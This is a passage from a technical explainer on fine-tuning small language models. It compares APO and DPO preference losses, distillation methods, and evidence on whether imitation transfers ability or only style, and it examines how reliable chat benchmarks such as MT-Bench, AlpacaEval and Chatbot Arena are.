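| +5, −15 | 0.127 | −0.440 | −0.258 |
| −10, −30 | 0.127 | −0.222 | −0.612 |

DPO gives the last two outcomes the same loss. APO-zero favors the one in which the chosen answer gains probability, and APO-down favors the one in which both answers lose it. APO-zero still doesn't guarantee that chosen answers gain probability, because its loss in the last row is below the starting value and lowering a rejected answer's probability can also lower that of a similar chosen answer. But APO-zero always adds a push to raise the chosen answer's probability.

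APO-zero and DPO also weight their updates differently. APO-zero scales each answer's update by σ(r)(1 − σ(r)), which is 0.25 when the reward r is 0 and about 0.05 when r is 3 or −3. An answer therefore has less effect as its probability moves away from the reference model's. DPO gives the most weight to the pairs that the model orders most wrongly, so a mislabeled pair can keep influencing the model.

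### Whether APO suits a strong teacher's answers

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 3 8B on 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts, building the preference pairs in four different ways. The table shows the change in score on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, averaged over checkpoints from 18 epochs.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
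|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better UltraFeedback answer | Worse UltraFeedback answer | −0.7 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Student's better answer | Student's worse answer | +0.6 | 0.0 | +1.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision of the student's answer | Student's answer | −1.7 | +2.9 | −5.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | Student's answer | −6.9 | −2.7 | −12.5 |

The first and third rows fit the theory. About 80% of the chosen UltraFeedback answers came from models weaker than the student, and APO-down worked best on that dataset. GPT-4 Turbo's revisions were better than the student's answers, and APO-zero worked best on those revisions. For the student's own answers, APO-down had the best average, but APO-zero had the best single checkpoint.

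In the last row, all three methods made the model worse when they used fresh GPT-4 Turbo answers, while plain SFT on the same answers raised its score by 0.5 points. A fresh answer from a strong teacher differs from the student's in wording, structure and style as well as quality, and the model can learn any of these differences. A revision keeps most of the original answer, so a larger share of the changes are improvements.

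The chosen answers in SmolLM3's pairs also came from a much stronger model, but training on them didn't cause this failure. One likely reason is that the chosen and rejected answers both came from Qwen3 models, which probably write in a similar style. The rejected answers also came from a model much weaker than SmolLM3, not from SmolLM3 itself.

In Hugging Face's first trial, APO-zero raised IFEval scores by 15 to 20 points over the SFT model in both modes. The trial's prompts included the kind of precise constraints that IFEval tests, so a large gain was unsurprising. Hugging Face chose APO-zero over DPO and other losses because it also had the best overall results on tests unlike the training data.

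For the final run, the team used 169,000 pairs, although extended reasoning had begun to suffer at 100,000 in trials. They set the learning rate to 0.000001, one-twentieth of the rate used in SFT. A rate of 0.000005 had scored higher for direct answers, but mostly because of one programming test.

The finished model scored 36.7% on AIME 2025 with reasoning and 9.3% without. It scored 30.0% with reasoning and 15.2% without on LiveCodeBench, and 41.7% with reasoning and 35.7% without on GPQA Diamond.

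### Repairing SmolLM3's long-context ability

SmolLM3's base model could handle inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. After the preference stage, the model's score on RULER, a test of long inputs, had dropped. Hugging Face traced the drop to the reasoning mid-training. The preference data didn't help restore long-input performance, because it contained nothing longer than 24,000 tokens.

Short preference data doesn't always cause this problem. SmolLM2's DPO examples were limited to 1,024 tokens, and its ability to use an 8,000-token context didn't decline. Mid-training on 140 billion tokens changes a model far more than a short DPO run does.

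The team fixed the problem without more training. It averaged the weights of several APO checkpoints, then combined the result with an earlier mid-training checkpoint that was still good at long inputs:

θ_final = 0.9 θ_APO + 0.1 θ_mid

A weight that is 0.50 in the APO model and 0.40 in the earlier checkpoint becomes 0.49 in the merged model. The merge therefore undoes a tenth of the change in each weight between the two models. That was enough to recover the base model's RULER score up to 128,000 tokens, and the model kept its other abilities across a wide range of tests.

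A 9 to 1 ratio won't suit every model, but a team can test several ratios in an afternoon. The method depends on keeping earlier checkpoints and testing abilities that the fine-tuning data doesn't cover.

### When a stronger teacher helps

A very strong teacher can write answers that a small student can't learn to match. *Ministral 3* found that this matters only at some stages.

Mistral Small 3.1 was a better teacher than the much stronger Mistral Medium 3 during pretraining, when the small models learned to reproduce a larger model's predictions. The paper calls this a *capacity gap*. But the students began as cut-down copies of Mistral Small, so its predictions may have been easier for them to learn. The comparison also used the 14-billion-parameter student, not the smallest one.

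During fine-tuning, the stronger teacher produced better students. A teacher that had been through preference training also produced substantially better students than one trained with SFT alone, and the advantage remained after the students' own preference training. SFT can therefore pass on some of what a teacher learned from preference training.

Ordinary SFT shows the student only the token that the teacher happened to write. Mistral AI instead used *logit distillation*, in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible token v:

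L = −Σᵥ p_teacher(v) log p_student(v)

If the teacher gives "red" a probability of 50%, "blue" 30% and "old" 20%, the student might learn only "red" from SFT on one answer, while with logit distillation it learns all three probabilities at once.

This mattered most for the three-billion-parameter reasoning model. Plain SFT on reasoning text made it verbose and repetitive, and it sometimes generated text without stopping. Logit distillation from another Mistral reasoning model, Magistral Small 1.2, made it less verbose and stabilized the reinforcement learning that followed.

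For a small student, these results suggest using a strong, preference-trained teacher to write the SFT answers and removing prompts that are too hard for the student. Preference pairs don't require as strong a model, since Geng and colleagues showed that the chosen answers can come from a weak one.

### Learning from the student's own answers

Both SFT and logit distillation usually train the student on text generated by the teacher. In use, the student continues its own text, including its mistakes, and a small model makes more of them. *On-policy distillation* addresses this by training on answers the student generates. The teacher computes its probabilities at every position of an answer in a single forward pass, and training moves the student's probabilities toward them.

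This gives much more feedback than a single score for the whole answer and needs only one answer per prompt. Hugging Face reproduces a comparison by Qwen3's developers, who started with a model already trained on a teacher's answers.

| Further training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
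| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored higher on every test while using a tenth of the computing time. The student had eight billion parameters, so the size of the gain may differ for a smaller model. The method needs access to the teacher's probabilities, which rules out many commercial models as teachers. It also normally requires the teacher and student to use the same tokenizer, though Hugging Face has developed a version that works with different ones.

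DPO can also use the student's own answers. The playbook cites an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B in which DPO on fixed pairs raised a math score from 47.4 to 53.7. Generating new pairs after every update raised it to 58.7. Generating them only every 100 updates worked just as well (58.9), which makes the approach more practical for a small team.

Mistral AI used this kind of *online DPO* for all its Ministral chat models. The student generates two answers to each prompt, and a reward model estimates how likely each is to be preferred. An answer stuck in a loop automatically loses, so training directly discourages a fault that fixed pairs may never contain. *Ministral 3* reports that people preferred the results to those of SFT or DPO on fixed pairs. A final round of online DPO clearly raised the chat scores of the two larger reasoning models, but the smallest improved only in Mistral AI's internal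 human evaluations.

Reinforcement learning is also possible at three billion parameters, but it needs care. After releasing SmolLM3, Hugging Face trained its direct-answer mode with rewards for correct answers to math problems. The model began writing long chains of reasoning, defeating the mode's purpose. Hugging Face then penalized answers longer than roughly 2,500 to 3,000 tokens, and training nearly doubled the AIME 2025 score while keeping answers short. Training the direct-answer and reasoning modes together remained unstable.

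Most recent small models go beyond Zephyr's fixed preference pairs. Alibaba trained the smaller Qwen3 models, down to 0.6 billion parameters, by distillation from its largest ones, including on-policy distillation. Ministral 3, released in its current form by January 2026, combines logit distillation with online DPO, and its reasoning versions add reinforcement learning. SmolLM3 stays closest to Zephyr's recipe, and its developers say they skipped reinforcement learning mostly for lack of time. Fixed pairs are still the easiest option for a team that has only public datasets and can't run a large teacher during training.

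## Testing whether the student gained ability or only style

A student trained on a stronger model's answers may learn to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may only learn to write like its teacher. Chat scores distinguish these outcomes poorly because judges often can't check whether a fluent answer is correct. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models on ChatGPT's output and compared them with their base models to test which had happened.

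### What imitating ChatGPT changed

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" fine-tuned GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output. The main dataset combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public collection comparing it with human writers, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord.

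About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, and ratings by GPT-4 showed the same trends. But the same training lowered the students' scores on Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
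|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 factual questions with answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Adding more of the broad data did not improve the students' knowledge, coding or problem solving, but it did make their answers look more like ChatGPT's. Using a larger base model improved all three abilities.

| Measure | Base LLaMA | After 150 million tokens | A second ChatGPT answer |
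|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Includes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

The last column compares ChatGPT with itself on the same prompts, so its scores are roughly the highest an imitator could reach. In one example, a user asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another. Like ChatGPT, the student gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its explanation was completely wrong. A rater who didn't know the subject would have had trouble noticing the errors.

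### How much the factual scores prove

Some of the fall from 17 to 10 may be a formatting effect rather than lost knowledge. The test requires an exact match with a short reference answer. If the reference is "2001", a model that replies "The film came out in 2001" gets no credit, and training on long conversations encourages that kind of reply. Gudibande and colleagues suspected a conflict between conversational training and the tests.

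The gain from the targeted data calls for the same caution. ChatGPT wrote those 6,000 examples in the style of ten questions from the benchmark's validation set, with answers of a few words. A set this small probably contained few of the facts tested, so much of the gain may have come from learning to answer briefly.

The training settings may also have damaged the base model's knowledge. The paper lists a learning rate of 0.002, a hundred times the one Zephyr's team used for SFT. If that isn't a misprint, it could have caused the damage regardless of the data. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that imitation improves style and that raters reward the improvement, but weaker evidence that imitation destroys knowledge.

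### The case that fine-tuning draws out what the base knows

Gudibande and colleagues argued that a fine-tuning set perhaps a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data can't supply the knowledge that separates LLaMA from ChatGPT, and can only teach the model to use what it already has. Such fine-tuning may even do harm, because training a student to state facts it didn't learn in pretraining teaches it to guess.

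In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) published a similar view the same month, which they called the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small dataset should be enough for that later training. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on only 1,000 examples, 750 of them from sources such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and 250 that they wrote or selected by hand.

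Crowd workers rated LIMA's answers to 300 prompts equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and text-davinci-003's 65% of the time. LIMA also beat the same base model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 machine-written examples. Its abilities extended somewhat beyond its training data. Zhou and colleagues rated 20 answers to kinds of request that the training set didn't cover, and judged 45% excellent and 20% failures.

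LIMA shows that 1,000 good examples can produce a convincing assistant when the base model is large. It doesn't establish where the assistant's knowledge came from, because its main evidence is human preference, and Gudibande and colleagues showed that human raters can miss factual errors.

A later experiment supports the hypothesis better. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter math model on correct solutions from two sources.

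| Source of the solutions | Score on new math problems |
|---|---|
| No further training | 62.6 |
| The model itself | 63.4 |
| A copy of the model after reinforcement learning | 74.2 |

The teacher was a copy that started from the same weights as the student. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for correct answers to math problems but gave it no textbook or stronger model to learn from. Its solutions still raised the student's score by 11.6 points. A large gain from a teacher can therefore come from better use of existing knowledge, even on a test with objectively correct answers.

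### The case that rich teacher data transfers skill

Most of the conversations that Gudibande and colleagues used contain answers with little of the work behind them, which makes it hard for a student to learn the method. In June 2023, Microsoft researchers released Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on millions of explanations from ChatGPT and GPT-4, many written after instructions to reason step by step. They reported that Orca more than doubled Vicuna's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and matched ChatGPT's.

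Orca and Vicuna-13B both started from LLaMA 13B, so the base model doesn't explain the difference between them. But Vicuna was a weak baseline, since its fine-tuning could have made it worse at following a test's format. Comparing Orca with the original LLaMA 13B would have measured the gain more directly.

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) provided much stronger evidence. R1 is a large model that learned through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length, checking its steps and trying other approaches. DeepSeek used it to produce about 800,000 training samples and trained six smaller models on them with SFT alone.

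| Model | AIME 2024 (competition math) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| R1 student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| R1 student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1 student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Same 32-billion base, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

These gains are hard to attribute to style, because an AIME answer is a single number that is either right or wrong. The last two rows are the most useful comparison because both models start from the same 32-billion-parameter base. The one DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning on math, code and science for more than 10,000 steps still finished well behind the one trained on R1's text. The smallest student beat GPT-4o by a wide margin in competition math but trailed it by 16 points in science, where a model needs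 more facts. This suggests that small students learn how to work through problems more readily than they learn facts.

The amount of teacher data matters more here than it did for LIMA. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares R1's students with models fine-tuned on s1K, a set of 1,000 selected reasoning examples. At 32 billion parameters, the s1K model scored 87.0% on MATH and R1's student scored 91.4%, but on the harder AIME the scores were 36.7% and 83.3%. At 1.5 billion, the gap was wide even on MATH (42.6% against 81.8%), although R1's student had the advantage of a math-specialized base model.

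### New problems solved, or old ones solved more often

A higher score can mean that a student solves problems its base never could, or that it more reliably solves those the base sometimes got right. Repeated attempts can separate the two. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k tries is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Training can make a model more reliable on a single try while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose that training raises one problem's success rate from 50% to 90% and lowers another's from 1% to zero. Average accuracy on a single try rises from 25.5% to 45%. But the average pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 tries, falls from 96% to 50%, because the model had a 92% chance of solving the second problem at least once before training and now has none.

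*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) applied this test to R1's seven-billion-parameter student. The student stayed clearly ahead of its base as the number of tries grew, so distillation had widened the range of problems it could solve. Reinforcement learning on the same base didn't widen that range.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues then trained their own student on a reasoning model's solutions, but only to problems the base could already solve at least occasionally. This improved the student's accuracy but not the range of problems it could solve, whereas DeepSeek's student improved in both. They concluded that a teacher's reasoning patterns raise accuracy, while only new knowledge widens the range. But DeepSeek's data was not limited to problems the base could already solve, and its student probably saw far more data. Practice on harder problems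 could therefore explain the wider range just as well as new knowledge.

### Doubts from 2026

Several newer studies question what these students have learned. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared R1's six students with six ordinary chat models from the same families. The table gives average accuracy.

| Task | Ordinary chat models | R1's students |
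|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 83.9 | 96.4 |
| Relations between objects | 78.7 | 87.2 |
| Judging whether statements are consistent | 91.7 | 93.3 |
| Arithmetic in numbers | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| Everyday causes | 64.8 | 67.1 |

The students were more accurate, mainly in formal reasoning. Hu and colleagues also measured whether the models reasoned longer on questions that took people longer. The correlation was 0.64 for R1, 0.53 for the ordinary chat models and 0.34 for the students. The students also used about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer as the chat models. Hu and colleagues concluded that the students had copied R1's verbosity without learning which problems need more work.

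That fault concerns efficiency more than ability, since a student can be inefficient and still solve more problems. The comparison is also imperfect because DeepSeek's seven-billion-parameter student started from a base model, not from the chat model in the study.

In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) raised a more serious problem: earlier studies often compared distilled students only with one another. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 chat models on about 5,000 worked math solutions and compared each student with the same model before fine-tuning. Most got worse at math. Students that received fewer updates lost less, so the training may have moved already well-tuned models away from good settings.

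The same researchers got better results on 15 reasoning tasks where the teachers were far ahead of the students. Most students improved with at most 150 training examples per task. With the strongest teacher, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy at closing sequences of brackets rose from 1% to about 50%. On counting objects, where the teachers' lead was smaller, a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 82% to between 40% and 56%. These results agree with the targeted experiment by Gudibande and colleagues, in which a narrow skill was much easier to teach than general ability.

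In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) examined students with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They stored the effect of training in small added matrices and found a part shared by students of long-reasoning teachers. When they deleted it, words such as "wait" and "recheck" fell to 0.2–10% of their earlier frequency, and the students then wrote short, complete solutions. In 41 of 54 student-teacher combinations, the students scored lower on math than their untrained versions.

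These students had clearly learned the style of reasoning without getting better at solving problems. However, each trained on only about 1,000 to 2,300 problems, and most students whose teachers gave short answers also got worse, so imitating long reasoning can't explain all of the losses. A student this small may also be unable to use a method that helps one with seven billion parameters.

Training can remove visible reflection as well as add it. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-8B went back over its earlier steps in every solution to chemistry problems before training. Only 10.6% of the teacher's training solutions included this kind of checking, and after SFT the student did it in 12.6% of its own. Signs of reflection such as the word "wait" are therefore a poor measure of ability.

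Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, found evidence that distillation transfers more than style. They calculated how probable each sentence in a distilled student's test answers was under the teacher and under the student's original version. A sentence counted as the teacher's if the teacher gave it a much higher probability. Students continued to write such sentences on new problems, and the sentences were associated with correct answers. But this method can't fully separate skill from style either, because "Let me check that" would count as the teacher's whether or not the check that follows is sound.

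Together, the studies suggest that a student gains ability when the teacher's answers include reasoning steps, the dataset is large or closely matched to the task, and the student has room to improve. They give little reason to expect a gain from training a chat model on a few thousand solutions if it already handles the task well.

### What preference training adds to the dispute

Gudibande and colleagues trained their students only with SFT. They noted that using the stronger model for RLHF or a similar method might give better results, but didn't test it. Zephyr and Starling were trained in roughly this way, and their MMLU scores stayed close to those of the models they started from. On this evidence, preference training mostly affects how a model answers.

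Preference training can change more than style. A preference pair can make a correct method more likely without supplying any new fact. Geng and colleagues raised a student's grade-school math score using preference pairs whose chosen answers came from a model no better than the student. A user would experience this as a gain in ability, although the student may only have become more consistent.

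Reinforcement learning experiments by Kim, Shrestha and colleagues also suggest that training can make a model solve some problems more reliably while it stops solving others. Of the problems their model had solved in 65 to 128 of 256 tries, 83% rose above 128 after training. Of those it had solved only one to four times, 17% dropped to zero. Their method rewarded the model's own correct answers, so the result may not carry over to DPO on fixed preference pairs. Measuring pass@k for Zephyr before and after DPO would test this directly.

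### A procedure for one's own model

Before training, a team can check whether the student has anything to learn from the teacher. Kajitsuka and colleagues gave teacher and student the same few worked examples in the prompt and compared their scores. Distillation usually helped on tasks where the teachers led by more than 30 percentage points on average. It was unreliable on the three tasks with leads of 20 to 30 points. This is a rough guide from one set of tasks, but the comparison takes far less compute than a training run.

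After training, the team should compare the base model, the SFT model and the final model on four kinds of test:

- **Closed-book facts:** short questions with no documents or search.
- **Mathematics:** problems with a single checkable answer.
- **Code:** programming tasks that a program can test.
- **Absent tasks:** kinds of problem that don't appear in the training data, such as puzzles the team writes itself. Searching the data for shared runs of words catches copies, but someone also has to check for the same task in different wording.

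The prompt should include the same worked examples for every model, and the scoring should accept a correct answer inside a longer sentence. Without the examples, the base model may fail only because its answers take the wrong form, and the student's gain will look like new ability. If the student was trained from a finished chat model, that model is the right baseline.

Small tests also need repeated runs. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student scored from 18.3 to 36.7 on AIME 2024, depending on the random seed. On larger tests, counting the questions whose result changed is more informative than comparing two averages. Suppose that, after training, a student gets 60 of 500 questions right that it previously got wrong, and 35 wrong that it previously got right. The net gain is 25 questions (five percentage points), with a standard error of about ten questions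 (√(60 + 35)). A gain of this size is probably real, but a net gain of ten questions could easily be chance.

| Result compared with the base | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Chat score rises, all four tests stay level | The student learned style and format | Have an expert check the facts in its answers |
| Facts fall, the other tests hold | Longer answers fail the scoring, or training damaged knowledge | Read the failures, then try a lower learning rate |
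| Math and code rise, absent tasks stay level | The student learned the kinds of problem it trained on | Look for test questions in the training data |
| Math, code and absent tasks rise, facts stay level | The student learned a more general way of working | Compare pass@k with the base |
| Facts rise on topics absent from the data | The student recalls existing knowledge better, or the format suits it | Give the base more examples in its prompt |
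| All four fall | Too many updates, or data worse than the model's earlier training | Test earlier checkpoints |

For pass@k, 16 or 32 tries at each of a few hundred problems will often be enough to see whether the base model catches up with the student. The problems need open-ended answers, because random guessing on a four-option question finds the right option within 16 tries 99% of the time.

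One more training run can separate format from skill. The team samples solutions from the base model, keeps the correct ones, and fine-tunes a second copy of the base model on them with the same settings used for the distilled student. This copy learns the format and gets similar practice without the teacher. If it performs as well as the student, the teacher's answers added little.

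## Testing whether the chat benchmark gains were real

Zephyr became well known largely because Tunstall and colleagues reported that it beat Llama 2 70B Chat on MT-Bench, 7.34 to 6.86, even though Llama had ten times as many parameters and was trained on a large amount of human feedback. On AlpacaEval, Llama scored higher, 92.7% to 90.6%. Other groups have since tested the same models on newer benchmarks, and thousands of people have voted on the models' answers.

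### The developers' own cautions

The 2.1-point gap on AlpacaEval has a standard error of about 1.4, so it doesn't reliably show which of the two models is better. Zephyr also scored above GPT-3.5 on AlpacaEval, where GPT-3.5 got 89.4%, but well below it on MT-Bench, where GPT-3.5 got 7.94. Tunstall and colleagues advised caution with the AlpacaEval results because its prompts may not represent real use. They also found Zephyr much worse than commercial models at math and coding, though competitive in several other MT-Bench categories.

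Their main concern was that GPT-4, as the judge, favors models distilled from it and long answers that may be wrong. One of their examples shows the problem with long answers. A startup spends $8,000 on software in its first year and half as much in its second, and the user asks for the total. The SFT model answered $16,000 in 13 words, while the DPO model worked through both years in 49 words and got the correct $12,000. The user then asked what the startup would spend in the third year if it halved the amount again. The SFT model wrongly answered $8,000, and the DPO model correctly answered $2,000. But the DPO model also added an unrequested three-year total of $12,000, when its own figures add up to $14,000, and a judge could miss an error like that in a longer answer.

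### What 80 conversations can detect

An MT-Bench score contains two kinds of random error. The first is variation between runs of the same test, because the model and the judge don't always produce the same text. This error seems small, since the scores of Mistral AI's chat model had a standard deviation of 0.07 over ten runs. The second comes from the choice of questions, because a different set of 80 conversations might favor a different model.

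The second error is larger, and repeated runs don't reveal it. Suppose the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of two points across MT-Bench's 80 conversations. The average difference then has a standard error of 2/√80, or about 0.22. An observed gap must exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant, and the test would reliably detect only true gaps of about 0.63 or more. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, these thresholds fall to 0.33 and 0.47. Zephyr's lead of 0.48 over Llama is therefore close to the smallest gap MT-Bench can establish.

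Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) measured this weakness across 20 leading models in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. They resampled each benchmark's results to get a 95% confidence interval for every model, then counted the pairs of models whose intervals didn't overlap. MT-Bench separated only 22.6% of the pairs, compared with 83.2% for the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2. Two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the models is significant, so the criterion is strict, but it was the same for both benchmarks.

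The same limit applies to the choice of training settings. Tunstall and colleagues charted MT-Bench scores for nine models trained with one to three epochs of SFT and one to three of DPO, and all nine scored between 6.98 and 7.26. Their advice to use one epoch of SFT and three of DPO therefore rests on differences that MT-Bench can barely detect.

Changes in the test set-up can matter more than either random error. In *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) retested several models while developing a way to improve chat models without further training.

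| Model | Earlier MT-Bench score | Score in the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 7.34 | 7.02 |
| Zephyr alpha, an earlier version | 6.88 | 6.85 |
| Starling alpha | 8.09 | 7.82 |
| Tülu 2 with DPO, 7B | 6.27 | 6.35 |
| Tülu 2 with DPO, 13B | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Tülu 2 with DPO, 70B | 7.89 | 7.79 |

If each score had a standard deviation of 0.07, two runs would typically differ by about 0.1, so Zephyr's fall of 0.32 is too large to be run-to-run variation. A newer version of GPT-4 or different generation settings may have caused it. A uniformly stricter judge can't explain it, because some scores hardly moved. At 7.02, Zephyr's lead over Llama shrinks to 0.16. However, Zheng, Wang and colleagues copied Llama's 6.86 from the public leaderboard, so the lead under identical conditions is unknown.

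### The four models on later tests

Chatbot Arena is the best check on GPT-4's judgments because people do the voting. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) gives the ratings from December 2023, soon after all three small models had appeared. The site later became LMArena, whose *Leaderboard Overview* ranks the models on all prompts and whose *Text Arena* (2025) gives ratings for hard prompts in October 2025.

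Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult questions that visitors had asked on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4, then repeats the comparison with the order swapped. *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) presented Arena-Hard's first leaderboard, which included Starling and Llama but not Zephyr or OpenChat.

In the table, the numbers in parentheses rank the models within each row.

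| Test | Judge | Zephyr | OpenChat 3.5 | Starling alpha | Llama 2 70B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, as first reported | GPT-4 | 7.34 (3) | 7.81 (2) | 8.09 (1) | 6.86 (4) |
| AlpacaEval, first version | GPT-4 | 90.6 (3) | 88.5 (4) | 92.0 (2) | 92.7 (1) |
| AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | GPT-4 Turbo | 10.2 (3) | – | 15.0 (1) | 13.9 (2) |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | GPT-4 Turbo | 13.2 (3) | – | 18.3 (1) | 14.7 (2) |
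| Arena-Hard | GPT-4 Turbo | – | – | 12.8 (1) | 11.6 (2) |
| Arena rating, December 2023 | People | 1045 (4) | 1077 (2) | 1083 (1) | 1069 (3) |
| Arena rank, all prompts, 2025 | People | 216th (4) | 191st (1) | 195th (2) | 195th (2) |
| Arena rating, hard prompts, 2025 | People | 1112 (4) | 1170 (1) | 1164 (2) | 1155 (3) |

People preferred Llama to Zephyr in all three Arena rows, the reverse of the MT-Bench result, but the difference was modest. Llama's 24-point lead in December 2023 means it would win about 53% of direct comparisons, and its 43-point lead on hard prompts in 2025 means about 56%. The hard-prompt lead is unlikely to be chance, because the ratings' margins of error are only 14 points for Zephyr and 8 for Llama.

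OpenChat and Starling did better. Their ratings are close to Llama 2 70B Chat's, and the small differences in 2025 are within the margins of error. The order also changed in late 2023. OpenChat was six points behind Llama in *leaderboard table 20231108* (2023), a copy of that November's Arena results, and eight points ahead a month later. Some small distilled models could therefore match Llama in human votes, but Zephyr did not.

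MT-Bench ranked the three small models in the same order as voters did in December 2023. But it wrongly put Llama last, 1.23 points behind Starling, when voters rated the two nearly equal. The Arena-Hard scores match the votes here, since those for Starling and Llama differ by less than their margins of error.

Zephyr's advantage over Mistral AI's first chat model, which is built on the same base model, also shrinks on hard prompts. Zephyr led by half a point on MT-Bench and is 16 places higher in the overall Arena ranking, but on hard prompts the two are about level, at 1112 and 1109. Zephyr's training seems to have improved its answers to ordinary requests more than to difficult ones, which fits its developers' warning about math and code.

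In 2024, Hugging Face included IFEval, which needs no judge, in a harder version of its Open LLM Leaderboard. Zephyr scored 43.8 on IFEval, well below the much smaller SmolLM2's 56.7, although SmolLM2 had been trained on similar prompts.

### How the length correction works

GPT-4 Turbo's bias toward long answers can change AlpacaEval 2 scores substantially. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested the baseline model against itself with different instructions. The model won 22.9% of comparisons when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

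Their correction estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. For each model, they fit a formula that predicts the judge's choice from three things:

P(win) = σ( a + b · tanh(d/s) + c · g )

*a* is the model's general strength relative to the baseline, and *d* is how many characters longer its answer is than the baseline's, divided by *s*, the standard deviation of those differences. The constant *b* measures how much length affects the judge's choice, and the tanh function limits the effect of extreme length differences. The last term accounts for each prompt's difficulty, *g*. After fitting the formula to the judge's choices, they set *d* to zero and average the predicted win probabilities over all 805 prompts.

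Suppose *a* is −1.5, *b* is 0.8, and an answer is one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's. Without the prompt term, the predicted chance of winning is 11%, which rises to 18% when the length difference is set to zero. The correction therefore raises the score of a model whose answers are shorter than those of the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, which average 2,049 characters.

After the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same instructions. The correlation between AlpacaEval 2's ranking and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with 38 models the increase was not quite statistically significant.

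D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out that the length correction needs both long and short answers from a model to estimate the effect of length. If nearly all of a model's answers are longer than the baseline's, the formula has to extrapolate to short ones, and AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. The correction also doesn't adjust for other features of style. For Arena-Hard, Li, Chiang and colleagues used a similar correction that also covers headings, bold text and lists. Asking Llama 3.1 70B for more detail raised its uncorrected score from 44.5 to 53.5, but with the wider correction, the detailed answers scored slightly lower than the ordinary ones (39.8 against 41.7).

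Length bias doesn't explain Zephyr's original lead over Llama. On AlpacaEval 2, the length correction adds 3.0 points to Zephyr's score and only 0.8 to Llama's, which suggests that Llama gained more from the length of its answers. The correction cuts Llama's lead on that benchmark from 3.7 points to 1.5, which could be due to chance. On Arena-Hard, where lengths are available for Starling, Starling's answers averaged 483 tokens and Llama's averaged 595.

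### How much of the DPO gain survives

Length could still account for some of the improvement from SFT to DPO. In UltraFeedback, the chosen answers average 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277, so a model can learn from the pairs to prefer longer answers. Zheng, Wang and colleagues started from the SFT model in Hugging Face's handbook and trained models on different shares of the pairs. The last row shows Hugging Face's own DPO model from that handbook.

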